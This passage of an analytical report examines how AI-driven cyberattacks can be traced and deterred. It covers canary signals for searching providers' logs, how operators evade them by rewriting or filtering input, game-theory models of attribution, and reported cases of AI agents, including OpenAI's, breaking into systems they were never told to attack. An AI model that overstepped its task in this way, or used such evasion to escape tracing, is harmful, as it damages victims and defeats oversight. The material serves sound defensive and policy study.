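2. The investigator notes when the agent read the material, then sends the signals and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the signals each one contains.
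4. The provider ranks the sessions that contain enough signals. It can then warn or suspend the account holders, or give the results to the investigator.

The investigator needs the provider to be honest and keep adequate logs, but doesn't need the operator's cooperation and never sees the text of unrelated customers' sessions.

The simplest signal is a random code that appears nowhere else. Chocron and colleagues tested such codes in conversations and hacking exercises, and the search recovered every one they planted. Ordinary software can still drop a code before it reaches the model, for instance by summarising a web page, so where the investigator puts it matters. A signal can also be any long, unique piece of text that the agent has read, so in principle a victim could search for a string that was already in its files when the agent broke in.

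Random codes work only against operators who aren't trying to hide. A more cautious operator can use a program to rewrite all incoming text before it reaches the model, which destroys any exact match. Chocron and colleagues use "semantic" canaries against such operators. These are combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and manner of speaking, or the purpose and layout of a web page. Rewording usually preserves them.

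For conversations, the researchers drew up a list of 30 properties. Suppose the investigator secretly picks five of them, which allows 142,506 combinations, and the provider counts a session as a match if it detects at least three of the five. An operator who knows the list but not the selection would have to suppress 28 of the 30 properties to be certain of avoiding a match, because any three that remained might be among the five. The properties are also supposed to carry information the agent needs, so removing them should make it worse at its task.

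The experiments covered synthetic conversations, real web pages, and 15 hacking exercises attempted by an agent running on a small model. The researchers planted five properties each time. They then tried general rephrasing and a targeted attack that looked for every property on the list and replaced it.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
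|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked very well in conversations, where each property appeared in only a few places. Planting nine properties instead of five brought detection after this attack back up to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers and made the messages about twice as long. In separate runs of the hacking exercises with six properties planted, the rewriting cut the share the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

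An operator who knows the whole system can also refuse to read anything that contains too many of the listed properties. In the experiments this always avoided a match, but it also discarded 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages and 43% of ordinary hacking sessions. That would badly hurt an attacker who needs to get into one particular organisation, but it would matter much less to someone who attacks whatever is exposed, because another attempt takes almost no effort.

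The false-match rates are a serious problem because they apply to every session in the time window. A rate of 10.6% would flag 1,060 of 10,000 innocent sessions. The strictest published setting for conversations, which plants nine properties and requires six to match, has a false-match rate of 0.2% but finds only 79% of the marked sessions. It would still flag about 2,000 of a million innocent sessions. A second search with fresh signals would cut that to about four if the errors were independent, but the chance of catching the right session both times would fall to 62%. Somebody would still have to examine the remaining suspects.

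The detection rates may be somewhat inflated because the marked examples in the web and hacking tests were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data to analyze. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

A correct match identifies an account, which may not belong to the attacker. The hacker in Zhuhai reached Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a third-party proxy, so a search could have led to the proxy's account first. Chocron and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the gap they want to close. A search could have led from the victim to OpenAI sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

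Agents could also carry identification. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, suggests attaching cryptographic credentials to an agent's traffic when it deals with critical infrastructure such as power or water systems. This could help trace a careless operator whose agent goes astray. A criminal would leave the credential off, but infrastructure operators could then treat unidentified agents with more suspicion. The paper also proposes a standard format for providers' alerts and an exchange where model and cloud companies could share them.

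### Models that nobody else can see

Credentials and canaries cannot trace an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines, because no provider monitors its use. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of their protocol, arguing that most capable agents, including malicious ones, rely on hosted models because these are stronger and more convenient. The gap in strength may be shrinking. Happe and colleagues write that small, locally run models used to be too weak for autonomous hacking, but that recent research has found some of them competitive.

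A company that hosts an open-weight model can log its use. The hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could have recorded the requests, but getting those records is difficult. *Dark models* argues that Chinese AI companies do not report crimes committed with their products, which makes attacks that use them harder to trace and stop. OpenAI, by contrast, had disabled an account it believed was linked to the same hacker before Unit 42 shared its findings.

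Chinese hackers are already using such models widely. *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, an August 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, cites evidence from the Taiwanese security research firm TeamT5. The firm says state-affiliated Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. It obtained scripts and logs that show hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations.

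A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system, though the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards against hacking. Western models are also in demand, but take more effort to trick. A group called Slime22 posed as an engineer doing a security test and got Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network.

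The doubling is weaker evidence than the logs. The report gives no totals or dates for comparison, and does not make clear how many groups ran the models on their own machines rather than through a hosted service. The groups might also have grown busier for other reasons.

TeamT5 could still identify the groups even when it could not tell which AI model they had used. Attackers' carelessness also still helps investigators. The same report describes a public shared drive where researchers found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese startup with about ten employees. The startup sold hacking tools to at least four groups, one of which overlapped with a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

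These methods work best when analysts can compare an attack with the attacker's earlier ones. A newcomer has none, and one who also runs the model privately leaves no logs with a provider. Investigators must then rely on servers, payments, the attacker's mistakes and intelligence sources. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states have the resources to trace the most sophisticated operations with much certainty. A small company has no spies or intercepted phone calls to draw on, and it may learn only the address of a hijacked computer.

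## What does doubt about the attacker's identity do to deterrence?

Investigators often identify only a likely suspect, and the victim then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to punish anyone. In the formula for an attacker's decision, this doubt lowers q, the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that the doubt also makes each attacker's q depend on how often the others attack.

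### The model

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and each is equally likely to get it. That attacker then decides whether to attack. The defender sees only a signal, which stands for everything investigators might find, such as server locations, coding style and the choice of target. The defender knows how likely each attacker is to produce each signal, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

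It can make three kinds of error:

- A false alarm is a signal of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the hackers were working for Michigan's Democratic Party, which wanted to simulate one.
- A missed attack looks like business as usual. While Stuxnet was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage.
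- The defender can also blame the wrong culprit. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for break-ins that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it, so x measures the gain as a fraction of the penalty. The defender suffers a large loss from any attack. Punishing the guilty party gives it a smaller benefit, y, perhaps by interrupting the attack or discouraging later ones. Punishing an innocent party costs an extra 1, for a payoff of y − 1. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β, punishing that suspect is worth y − (1 − β) on average. The defender therefore retaliates only if

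β > 1 − y

If y is 0.3, for example, the defender has to be more than 70% sure. Because y is never negative, the defender always wants to punish an attacker it is certain about. Baliga and colleagues assume this to separate doubt about identity from the older worry that a government might not dare to carry out its threats.

An attacker attacks if x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment. Only the increase matters, because a false alarm could bring punishment even if the attacker held back.

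### How one attacker's aggression shelters the others

The defender's confidence depends on the evidence and also on how often each suspect attacks. With two attackers, A and B, the probability that B is responsible for a given piece of evidence is

bv / (au + bv + f)

Here a and b are how often A and B attack, u and v are the chances that their attacks produce this evidence, and f is how often that evidence appears as a false alarm.

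Suppose evidence points to A in 80% of A's attacks and 30% of B's, and otherwise points to B. There are no false alarms, and the defender needs 70% confidence.

| Attacks by A | Attacks by B | Evidence against A is right | Evidence against B is right | Whom the defender punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 78% | Whichever one the evidence points to |
| 3 | 1 | 89% | 54% | Only A |
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 70% | A, with B on the borderline |
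| 3 | 3 | 73% | 78% | Whichever one the evidence points to |

When A triples its attacks, more of the evidence that points to B comes from A's attacks. The defender stops acting on that evidence, so the chance that it punishes B after one of B's attacks falls from 70% to zero, even though B is no better at hiding and the investigators are as skilled as before. B can now double its own attacks before the evidence against it is again reliable enough for the defender to act on.

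Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others never attack less and typically attack more. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga gives the example of an America that has come to expect attacks from Russia: "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

The process eventually stops because the defender's suspicion depends on how often attackers attack relative to one another. In the last row of the table, both have tripled their attacks, and the defender is as confident about who attacked as it was at the start. This is also why the model has only one equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody wants to depart. If there were two, one calmer and one more violent, the attacker whose attacks had grown by the largest proportion would be more suspect in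 the violent one. The defender would punish it more, so it ought to attack less, which contradicts the assumption that its attacks had grown. By contrast, some models of ordinary crime allow self-fulfilling crime waves, because each extra crime strains the police.

Suspicion also narrows the differences in how aggressive attackers are. When the evidence is equally good for every attacker, a more aggressive one draws more punishment, so it attacks only when the gains are bigger. A milder attacker is shielded because suspicion for its attacks can fall on the aggressive one. If the defender ignored the milder attacker, however, that attacker could attack without being punished.

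### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Investigators can improve in several ways, and some of them make attacks more common.

| Change | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens | Each alarm is more believable, so the defender punishes more readily |
| Noticing more attacks, with suspects as easy to tell apart as before | Strengthens | A larger share of alarms are real |
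| Noticing more attacks that clearly identify the culprit | Strengthens | The defender can punish more without confusing anyone |
| Missing an attack instead of finding evidence too weak to punish the real culprit | Strengthens | The weak evidence no longer casts doubt on evidence against others |
| Noticing more attacks whose culprit is hard to identify | Can weaken | The new cases make existing evidence less reliable |
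| Refining evidence that already leads to punishment | Can weaken | Evidence without the new detail starts to look like a false alarm |

Missing an attack could help the defender, as the two-attacker example shows. After A has tripled its attacks, a fifth of them still look like B's work, and the defender punishes nobody for those. If the defender failed to notice them, all its remaining evidence against B would be correct, and it could punish B again.

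Baliga and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how noticing more attacks can do harm. Israel attacks Iran at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%, and Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75% confident of the attacker's identity. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. When it detects one, the evidence either probably indicates Israel or can come only from a Saudi attack.

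Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the evidence from the ones it used to miss points to Saudi Arabia. At the old rates of attack, evidence against Saudi Arabia is now right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking whenever it can. That reduces Iran's confidence in its evidence against Israel from 76% to 62%, so Iran stops punishing anyone, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

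In another example, the United States suspects North Korea when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, though this can be a false alarm. North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American investigators then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of its attacks. When the servers are the only evidence, they begin to doubt that there was an attack, and retaliate a third of the time instead of two-thirds. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

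Searches of AI providers' logs might have the same effect. If such searches often identified a group's account, a search that found nothing would make investigators doubt that the group was responsible.

These perverse results occur only if attackers know roughly how good the defender's attribution is. An improvement that the defender keeps secret can only help the defender. More information also makes retaliation more accurate for any given number of attacks, so the defender may still benefit overall if attacks do relatively little damage.

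### Which attackers do others imitate?

In a version of the model with false flags, one attacker can disguise its attacks as someone else's. Baliga and colleagues find that it prefers to imitate attackers who are aggressive, easy to copy, easy to detect and easy to identify. An easily identified group is useful to imitate because the evidence nearly always points to it when it does attack, so a defender that finds such evidence has little reason to suspect anyone else.

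American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony. Russian hackers also used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East. These cases fit the prediction about who makes a good disguise. The shelter effect also implies that Russia would have attacked less without a disguise, but the cases do not show this.

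A country that other attackers often imitate can also plausibly blame its own attacks on them. Baliga and colleagues think this partly explains why the United States was so reluctant to retaliate for intrusions that seemed to come from China.

AI could make more groups easy to imitate. Balassone and colleagues had an AI agent imitate five groups, each with at least 30 publicly documented techniques that the agent could have used in the tests. The groups that analysts have studied most closely may therefore become the easiest to imitate, and many of them are already attractive to impersonate because they are so active.

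*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that shared AI tools could also make attacks harder to attribute, even when no attacker is trying to disguise itself. Suppose the evidence points to the right culprit in only 60% of A's attacks and 60% of B's. If both attack equally often, the defender is never more than 60% sure who attacked, so it punishes neither.

### Committing to punish in advance

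The defender in the basic model retaliates less than it would have liked to threaten beforehand, because punishment can't prevent an attack that has already happened. If it can commit in advance, for example through standing military orders, it does better to promise more punishment after some kinds of evidence. Every attacker then attacks less, or at least no more.

A defender that can commit itself in advance should not promise to retaliate more often after every kind of evidence. In one example, a defender that cannot commit itself retaliates half the time after strong evidence and half the time after ambiguous evidence. With commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. The firm threat after strong evidence prevents so many attacks that most of the remaining ambiguous signals are false alarms. Baliga and colleagues therefore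 criticise proposals to hold a government responsible for every attack launched from its territory, since location is weak evidence.

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence. Adding a milder option can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use that option instead of a harsher one. The model leaves out some objections to threatening extreme force, including the danger of making nuclear retaliation seem normal.

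Extra threats are most useful against the attacker that is easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive one. An attacker is easy to deter if its attacks are easy to attribute, or if a slightly higher risk of punishment would dissuade it. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay by the same three scholars, therefore criticizes the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy for focusing narrowly on China and Russia. Wolitzky told MIT News that concentrating on the most likely culprits "could be a big mistake". Deterring a more responsive country would also make other countries' attacks easier to attribute, because that country would be a less plausible suspect.

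In a later model, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) let a defender send signals about its ability to retaliate, which a single attacker cannot verify. Such signals can deter the attacker, but in one equilibrium the defender gains by luring it into attacking more. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) replaces the single defender with a coalition that votes on retaliation, and compares how well different voting rules deter. Voting complicates the commitment to retaliate, because an attacker has to predict the outcome of the vote as well as that of the investigation.

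### An attacker that ignores punishment

Baliga and colleagues do not discuss AI systems, but their model can include an attacker that nobody can deter because its gain always exceeds the penalty, so it attacks at every opportunity. They come close to this idea when they suggest that attacks by independent hackers might make the United States unwilling to respond to real attacks by Iraq.

Suppose A is a runaway AI system, one that attacks other people's computers and that nobody can control, and B is a state. The percentages are those in the table, and A and B have equally many opportunities to attack. If B attacked at fewer than two-thirds of its opportunities, the evidence against it would be less than 70% reliable, so the defender would not punish B, and B would have no reason to hold back. B therefore attacks at about two-thirds of its opportunities, even if it gains very little compared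 with the penalty. If A were another state that feared punishment, the same threats could deter both completely.

Threatening A achieves nothing here, but stopping its attacks by other means would help a great deal. If hardening or disruption halved A's attacks, a B that gains little from attacking would also halve its own, because it would have less cover. Defences against runaway AI would then also help deter states.

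A defender could reduce this cover by committing in advance to punish B on weaker evidence. But when A attacks three times as often as B, 46% of that retaliation would punish B for something the AI did.

All of this depends on the AI's attacks resembling the state's. If evidence pointed to B in only 2% of A's attacks rather than 20%, B would be safe from punishment only while A attacked more than 15 times as often as B. The model gives every attacker the same number of opportunities, so B could use only about one in fifteen of its own. A real AI system might try thousands of targets at once and so provide much more cover. A state that wants concessions also has to make its demands known, which can reveal that it is the attacker, so a runaway AI would offer better cover for spying than for blackmail.

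### Suspects missing from the list

The defender in the model has a complete list of possible attackers, and knows roughly how aggressive each one is and what evidence its attacks leave. But a runaway AI might not be on any defender's list. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face's guesses about the attacker did not include a laboratory that had lost control of its own test. In the two-attacker example, a defender that didn't know about A's extra attacks would still consider its evidence against B 78% reliable, when the true figure was 54%. The extra attacks would then not protect B from punishment, and the defender would punish B for attacks by the AI.

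A state could use the possibility of a runaway AI as cover for an attack, even if no such AI existed, as long as the victim thought it plausible. The state might make the attack look like the work of an uncontrolled agent, or claim that one of its own agents had escaped.

The defender could add "someone else" to its list of suspects, but it would have to guess how often this unknown party attacks and what evidence it leaves. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) counts the model among those that assume a known set of players, and studies what happens without that assumption. An agent that wants to survive has found another one nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or leave it alone, while agents it has not noticed may help or harm it. Dam finds that, unless the alternatives are certain to be fatal, the choice that would be best with nobody else around is guaranteed to remain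 best only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is below a threshold, which is always under 50%. When the known agent is an aggressor, the threshold for striking it is 44.5% over two further rounds and 3.9% over two hundred.

Those figures do not apply to cyberattacks, because Dam's agent is trying to survive rather than to punish the right party. But governments face the same problem, since a government may have excellent evidence about the known suspects and still choose badly if there is a substantial chance that somebody else is involved.

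The model also assumes that attackers are separate from one another, and that each is either guilty or innocent. But a runaway AI might have begun as a state's own hacking tool. An article in Just Security warns that if a government lost control of such agents, the result could escalate into direct military confrontation. The victim would have to decide whether losing control of an agent deserves the same punishment as ordering the attack. Baliga and colleagues propose extending their model to states that both attack and defend. In the extended model, a state that suffered retaliation for someone else's attack might hit back and widen the conflict, or do nothing because it could not tell who had hit it.

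*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They favoured "mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so no single response would suit every suspect. The report does not describe anyone playing a state deciding whether to attack under cover of the confusion, so the exercise does not test whether other attackers would exploit the defender's difficulty.

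## Have threats of punishment restrained states?

Governments are often fairly sure who attacked them and still do little about it, whereas Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender always wants to punish an attacker when it is certain of the attacker's guilt. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, reviewed eleven well-known state operations and found fairly strong attribution in all of them, but almost no legal consequences or compensation. One was NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10bn of damage across 65 countries in 2017. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers three years later, but no state has paid for the damage.

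Threats of punishment may still have kept states from launching worse attacks, but scholars disagree about whether they have. Scholars also disagree about whether the failures of deterrence show that punishment can't work or only that governments have seldom tried it.

### Can retaliation be aimed and repeated?

Libicki (2009) makes the classic sceptical case in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. Libicki asks whether a victim can identify the attacker, threaten something the attacker values, and strike more than once. The answers were clearly yes for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but Libicki doubts all three for cyberattacks.

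Retaliatory cyberattacks are hard to aim because their damage is hard to predict. It depends on how the target's software is running and how quickly its staff notice and repair the problem. Naming the target in advance adds to the difficulty. If the United States threatened to disable China's Three Gorges Dam in return for an attack on the Hoover Dam, China could strengthen the Three Gorges Dam's defences or disconnect it from outside networks. The worst outcome for the retaliating government would be to announce an attack and carry it out with no noticeable effect.

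Repeated retaliation by cyberattack is difficult because each attack reveals the weakness it used. The other side fixes that weakness, perhaps decides that it is now safe, and keeps attacking. Retaliation also cannot disarm the other side, whose hackers need little more than a cheap computer and a network connection.

Attackers use up their tricks in the same way, so Libicki expects deterrence to become less important relative to defence as attacks continue. AI may weaken this part of the argument. The "exploit_agent" system that Google found could turn each newly published fix into an attack, and a government with similar tools could replace its used-up weapons faster. But the government would still struggle to predict how much damage the new weapons would do.

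Libicki also points out that the attacker has to believe the rival has traced the attacks to it. A state that has hacked a rival for years, as several other states have, may wonder why it is suddenly being singled out for punishment. If it decides that the rival is guessing, or is really retaliating over a trade dispute, it has no reason to think that stopping the attacks would protect it.

The 2007 cyberattack on Estonia shows that a victim may have little evidence to act on. After the government moved a Russian war memorial, thousands of hijacked computers flooded Estonian government and bank websites with traffic. Many people blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and did not help investigators. Libicki reports only one conviction, of an Estonian of Russian descent. Libicki thinks an Estonian threat of retaliation probably would not have prevented the attack.

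In one respect, threats are more believable in cyberspace than in nuclear strategy, because a country that retaliates with a cyberattack will almost certainly survive, while one that retaliates with nuclear weapons may be destroyed in return. The problems of aiming and repetition arise only when the retaliation is itself a cyberattack. Trade sanctions, for example, do not depend on an unpatched flaw. Libicki suggests that the United States may want to exhaust diplomatic, economic and legal measures first. But any form of retaliation can hit the wrong party or escalate the conflict.

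### Are large attacks easier to deter than small ones?

*Tipping the Scales* (Lindsay, 2015) argues that the many small attacks that go unpunished are weak evidence about whether states can deter large ones. A victim that has suffered serious damage will pay for a longer investigation and accept more risk to punish the culprit. A large operation also gives the attacker more chances to make a revealing mistake. Deterrence should therefore work against the most damaging attacks and usually fail against the rest.

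A made-up example shows why the size of the attack matters. Suppose the chance that the victim identifies and punishes an attacker rises by one percentage point for every $10m the attacker gains, and that the penalty is four times the gain. The table leaves out the cost of attacking and the chance of failure.

| Attacker's gain | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does the attack pay? |
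|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 5% | $200m | $10m | Yes |
| $250m | 25% | $1bn | $250m | It breaks even |
| $500m | 50% | $2bn | $1bn | No |

Doubling the gain from an attack doubles both the chance of punishment and the penalty, so the expected penalty quadruples. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a large theft into smaller ones. Five separate thefts of $50m bring in $250m with a combined expected penalty of only $50m, unless the victim recognises them as one campaign and responds to the total.

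Nye similarly suggests in *Deterrence in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019) that major states may be easier to deter from destroying an electricity grid than from lesser attacks. He compares deterring cyberattacks to deterring crime, which governments can reduce but not eliminate.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017) argue in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* that the United States should stop basing its cyber strategy on deterrence and instead operate continuously against its rivals. Computer networks keep rivals in constant contact, they say, so a government that holds back and issues threats lets its rivals gain an advantage. Harknett described himself as "fighting a paradigm" in an interview for Fifth Domain's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017).

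These scholars disagree with Lindsay less than that suggests. Fischerkeller and Harknett object mainly to using deterrence against hacking short of an armed attack, where Lindsay also expects it to fail. Fischerkeller and Harknett have since described a tacit agreement among states to "compete robustly short of armed conflict". Fear of retaliation is an obvious possible reason that the competition stays below that level.

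Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, doubts that scholars have the evidence to settle whether threats of punishment have restrained states. Scholars have mostly borrowed their theories from other fields, armed forces keep their operations secret, and the available databases of cyber conflict are poor. Soesanto also complains that researchers misclassify things as minor as phishing emails as cyberattacks. More basically, governments have not decided which activities they want to deter, so nobody can yet say what would count as a failure.

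Lindsay's argument is vulnerable to the criticism that, if deterrence works only against large attacks, defenders of the argument can dismiss any attack that happens as too small to count. To answer this, they would have to say in advance how large an attack must be to count.

In *Beyond Denial*, a Microsoft-funded report from the Stimson Center in Washington, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) blame governments rather than deterrence theory when threats fail to restrain states. They call effective deterrence "primarily a question of political resolve" and want states to say which acts they will punish and then punish them. They explain that governments rarely do this for espionage because almost every state spies, and a government that severely punished foreign spies could expect the same treatment for its own.

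After President Trump ordered a review of deterrence in 2017, American officials set two aims. They wanted the United States and its allies to remain free of cyberattacks that amount to a use of force, and they wanted a large, lasting reduction in lesser attacks. Deterrence can at least be judged against these aims, although states have not agreed on what counts as a use of force.

### The 2015 agreement with China

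The most likely success against lesser attacks is an agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

The United States had already threatened punishment. Its prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and War on the Rocks' *In Search of Cyber Deterrence* (2015) records that in April 2015 Obama gave the Treasury power to sanction foreign hackers. By late August, newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

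Chinese hacking did fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The break-ins it attributed to them had dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

The agreement probably didn't cause most of the decline, which FireEye dated from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promise. The charges against the five officers fit the timing better, and they were a form of punishment. But Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officials in the same period, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, so the groups may have become better at hiding.

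Whatever caused the fall, it did not settle the matter. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

The agreement still gives some support to Siebens and Pytlak's explanation. The United States maintained that it did not steal secrets to benefit its own companies, so it could threaten to punish such theft without condemning its own spies. China also had valuable trade with the United States to protect. Few other disputes over hacking offer both advantages.

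### Charges, sanctions and seizures

Since then, American officials have continued to name and charge individual hackers. The Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* accused seven people of working in a group that served China's Ministry of State Security. The Treasury sanctioned two of them the same day. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 more Chinese nationals, including two police officials, in what it called an effort to "disrupt and deter" their hacking. None of the 12 was in custody, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers who targeted key US infrastructure charged by Justice Department*.

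Criminal charges can make foreign travel dangerous for a hacker, and sanctions can freeze money held abroad. These penalties fall mostly on employees and contractors, while the government that wanted the information keeps it. If that government protects its hackers, it may suffer little more than embarrassment.

One long campaign shows how weak the deterrent effect of threats can be. Lee dates the operations of a group called QTFY from May 2018 to June 2026, when it scanned an American election system and failed to get in. The group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's security ministry and army. The Justice Department (2026) lists NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the department itself among the victims.

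QTFY therefore kept working while American prosecutors were charging other Chinese hackers. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group exploited devices in more than 130 countries. A tool called QTRouter hid the group by sending its traffic through infected devices, so that attacks seemed to come from other countries and sometimes from close to the victim. Another tool, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable machines.

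On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized the domains that both tools relied on. The FBI's director said that they had "shut these platforms down". The seizure interrupted an eight-year campaign, but nobody has shown that it ended the campaign. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes that the two tools were only part of a larger system. They were easy to seize because their makers had written fixed domain names into the code.

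Earlier seizures give little reason to expect the hackers to stop. American authorities disrupted one Chinese botnet in December 2023, and a sister network has since more than doubled in size. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a later operation against another network of more than 200,000 devices, whose operators tried and failed to prevent the takedown. Uren sees a cycle in which the United States finds and disrupts these networks and China rebuilds them. The seizures disrupt China's operations by depriving it of time and equipment, but there is no sign that they have changed what it wants to do.

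Two thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges are harder to reconcile with Lindsay's argument. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5bn from Bybit, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days later. In late October 2026 hackers took about $6.3bn from Binance, and The Record reported that November, in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, that the FBI had blamed North Korea again. Both thefts were very large and quickly attributed, so by Lindsay's reasoning they should have been among the easier attacks to deter.

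North Korea, however, was already under heavy sanctions and has little trade to lose. In the table above, the penalty grows with the size of the attack, but governments can't keep raising it on a state from which they have already taken most of what they can. Deterring the largest attacks therefore also depends on who the attacker is.

### Why has nobody caused a catastrophe?

No known cyberattack has done damage in the United States on the scale of a military strike. Officials could claim this as a success for their first aim, but it is weak evidence that threats work, because there are several other possible explanations.

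States may have refrained from major cyberattacks because they couldn't carry them out or saw little point in them. Libicki argues that the effects of cyberattacks are usually temporary, and that a society under attack repairs its weaknesses and becomes harder to coerce. A state may also be waiting for a war. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon had access to American infrastructure for at least five years, and that access would be most valuable in wartime.

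Suppose an analyst initially gives deterrence a 50% chance of working. Suppose also that the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95% if deterrence works and 80% even if it doesn't, because few states have both the ability and a motive to cause one. Ten years without a catastrophe should then raise the analyst's confidence in deterrence only from 50% to 54%.

Adversaries with no reason to hold back make a better test. Libicki observes that Serbia in 1999, Iraq in 2003 and al-Qaeda since at least 1998 were already in open conflict with the United States, yet none had carried out a known cyberattack against it. Threats of retaliation can hardly explain this. More likely, they lacked the skill or had better uses for their effort.

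Russia offers some evidence that threats of punishment do restrain states. Its hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again a year later, but they did not do the same to the United States, which could have hit back much harder. Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for the difference. But Russia was also fighting in Ukraine at the time and had more to gain from a blackout there.

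### Cheaper attacks by more states

AI agents lower the cost of attacks that states already carry out without being punished. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. These totals are a poor measure of how many attempts were serious, but when Lee met officials and business leaders in Taiwan in July 2026, they mentioned the 2024 figure without much alarm. If victims have grown used to attacks on that scale, a state can launch many more before anyone considers retaliating.

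AI agents also make it easier for states to stay below the threshold in Lindsay's argument. A state that once had enough hackers for a few large operations could run hundreds of small ones, each too minor for the victim to investigate thoroughly. Operations run by agents also need fewer people, which leaves prosecutors with fewer hackers to charge and intelligence agencies with fewer potential informants.

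Cheaper operations should matter less to a major power that can already damage another country's infrastructure. If fear of retaliation holds it back, lower costs will not remove that fear. Weaker states are more worrying. Some may have refrained from large attacks only because they lacked the skill, which AI agents could supply. If so, the past rarity of such attacks is a poor guide to the future.

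### The excuse that an agent exceeded its orders

States could already blame an attack on someone who acted without permission. Libicki writes that attacks might come from rogue officials, well-connected criminals or patriotic hackers. Their superiors may be unable to prevent these attacks because one hacker's keystrokes look much like another's to a supervisor, whereas a commander can see a tank cross a border.

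A government could admit that its AI agent carried out an attack and still deny having ordered it. That claim would be hard to dismiss after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without being told to. The denial would not prevent attribution, but it would reduce the penalty, because other governments will usually punish an accident less severely than a deliberate attack.

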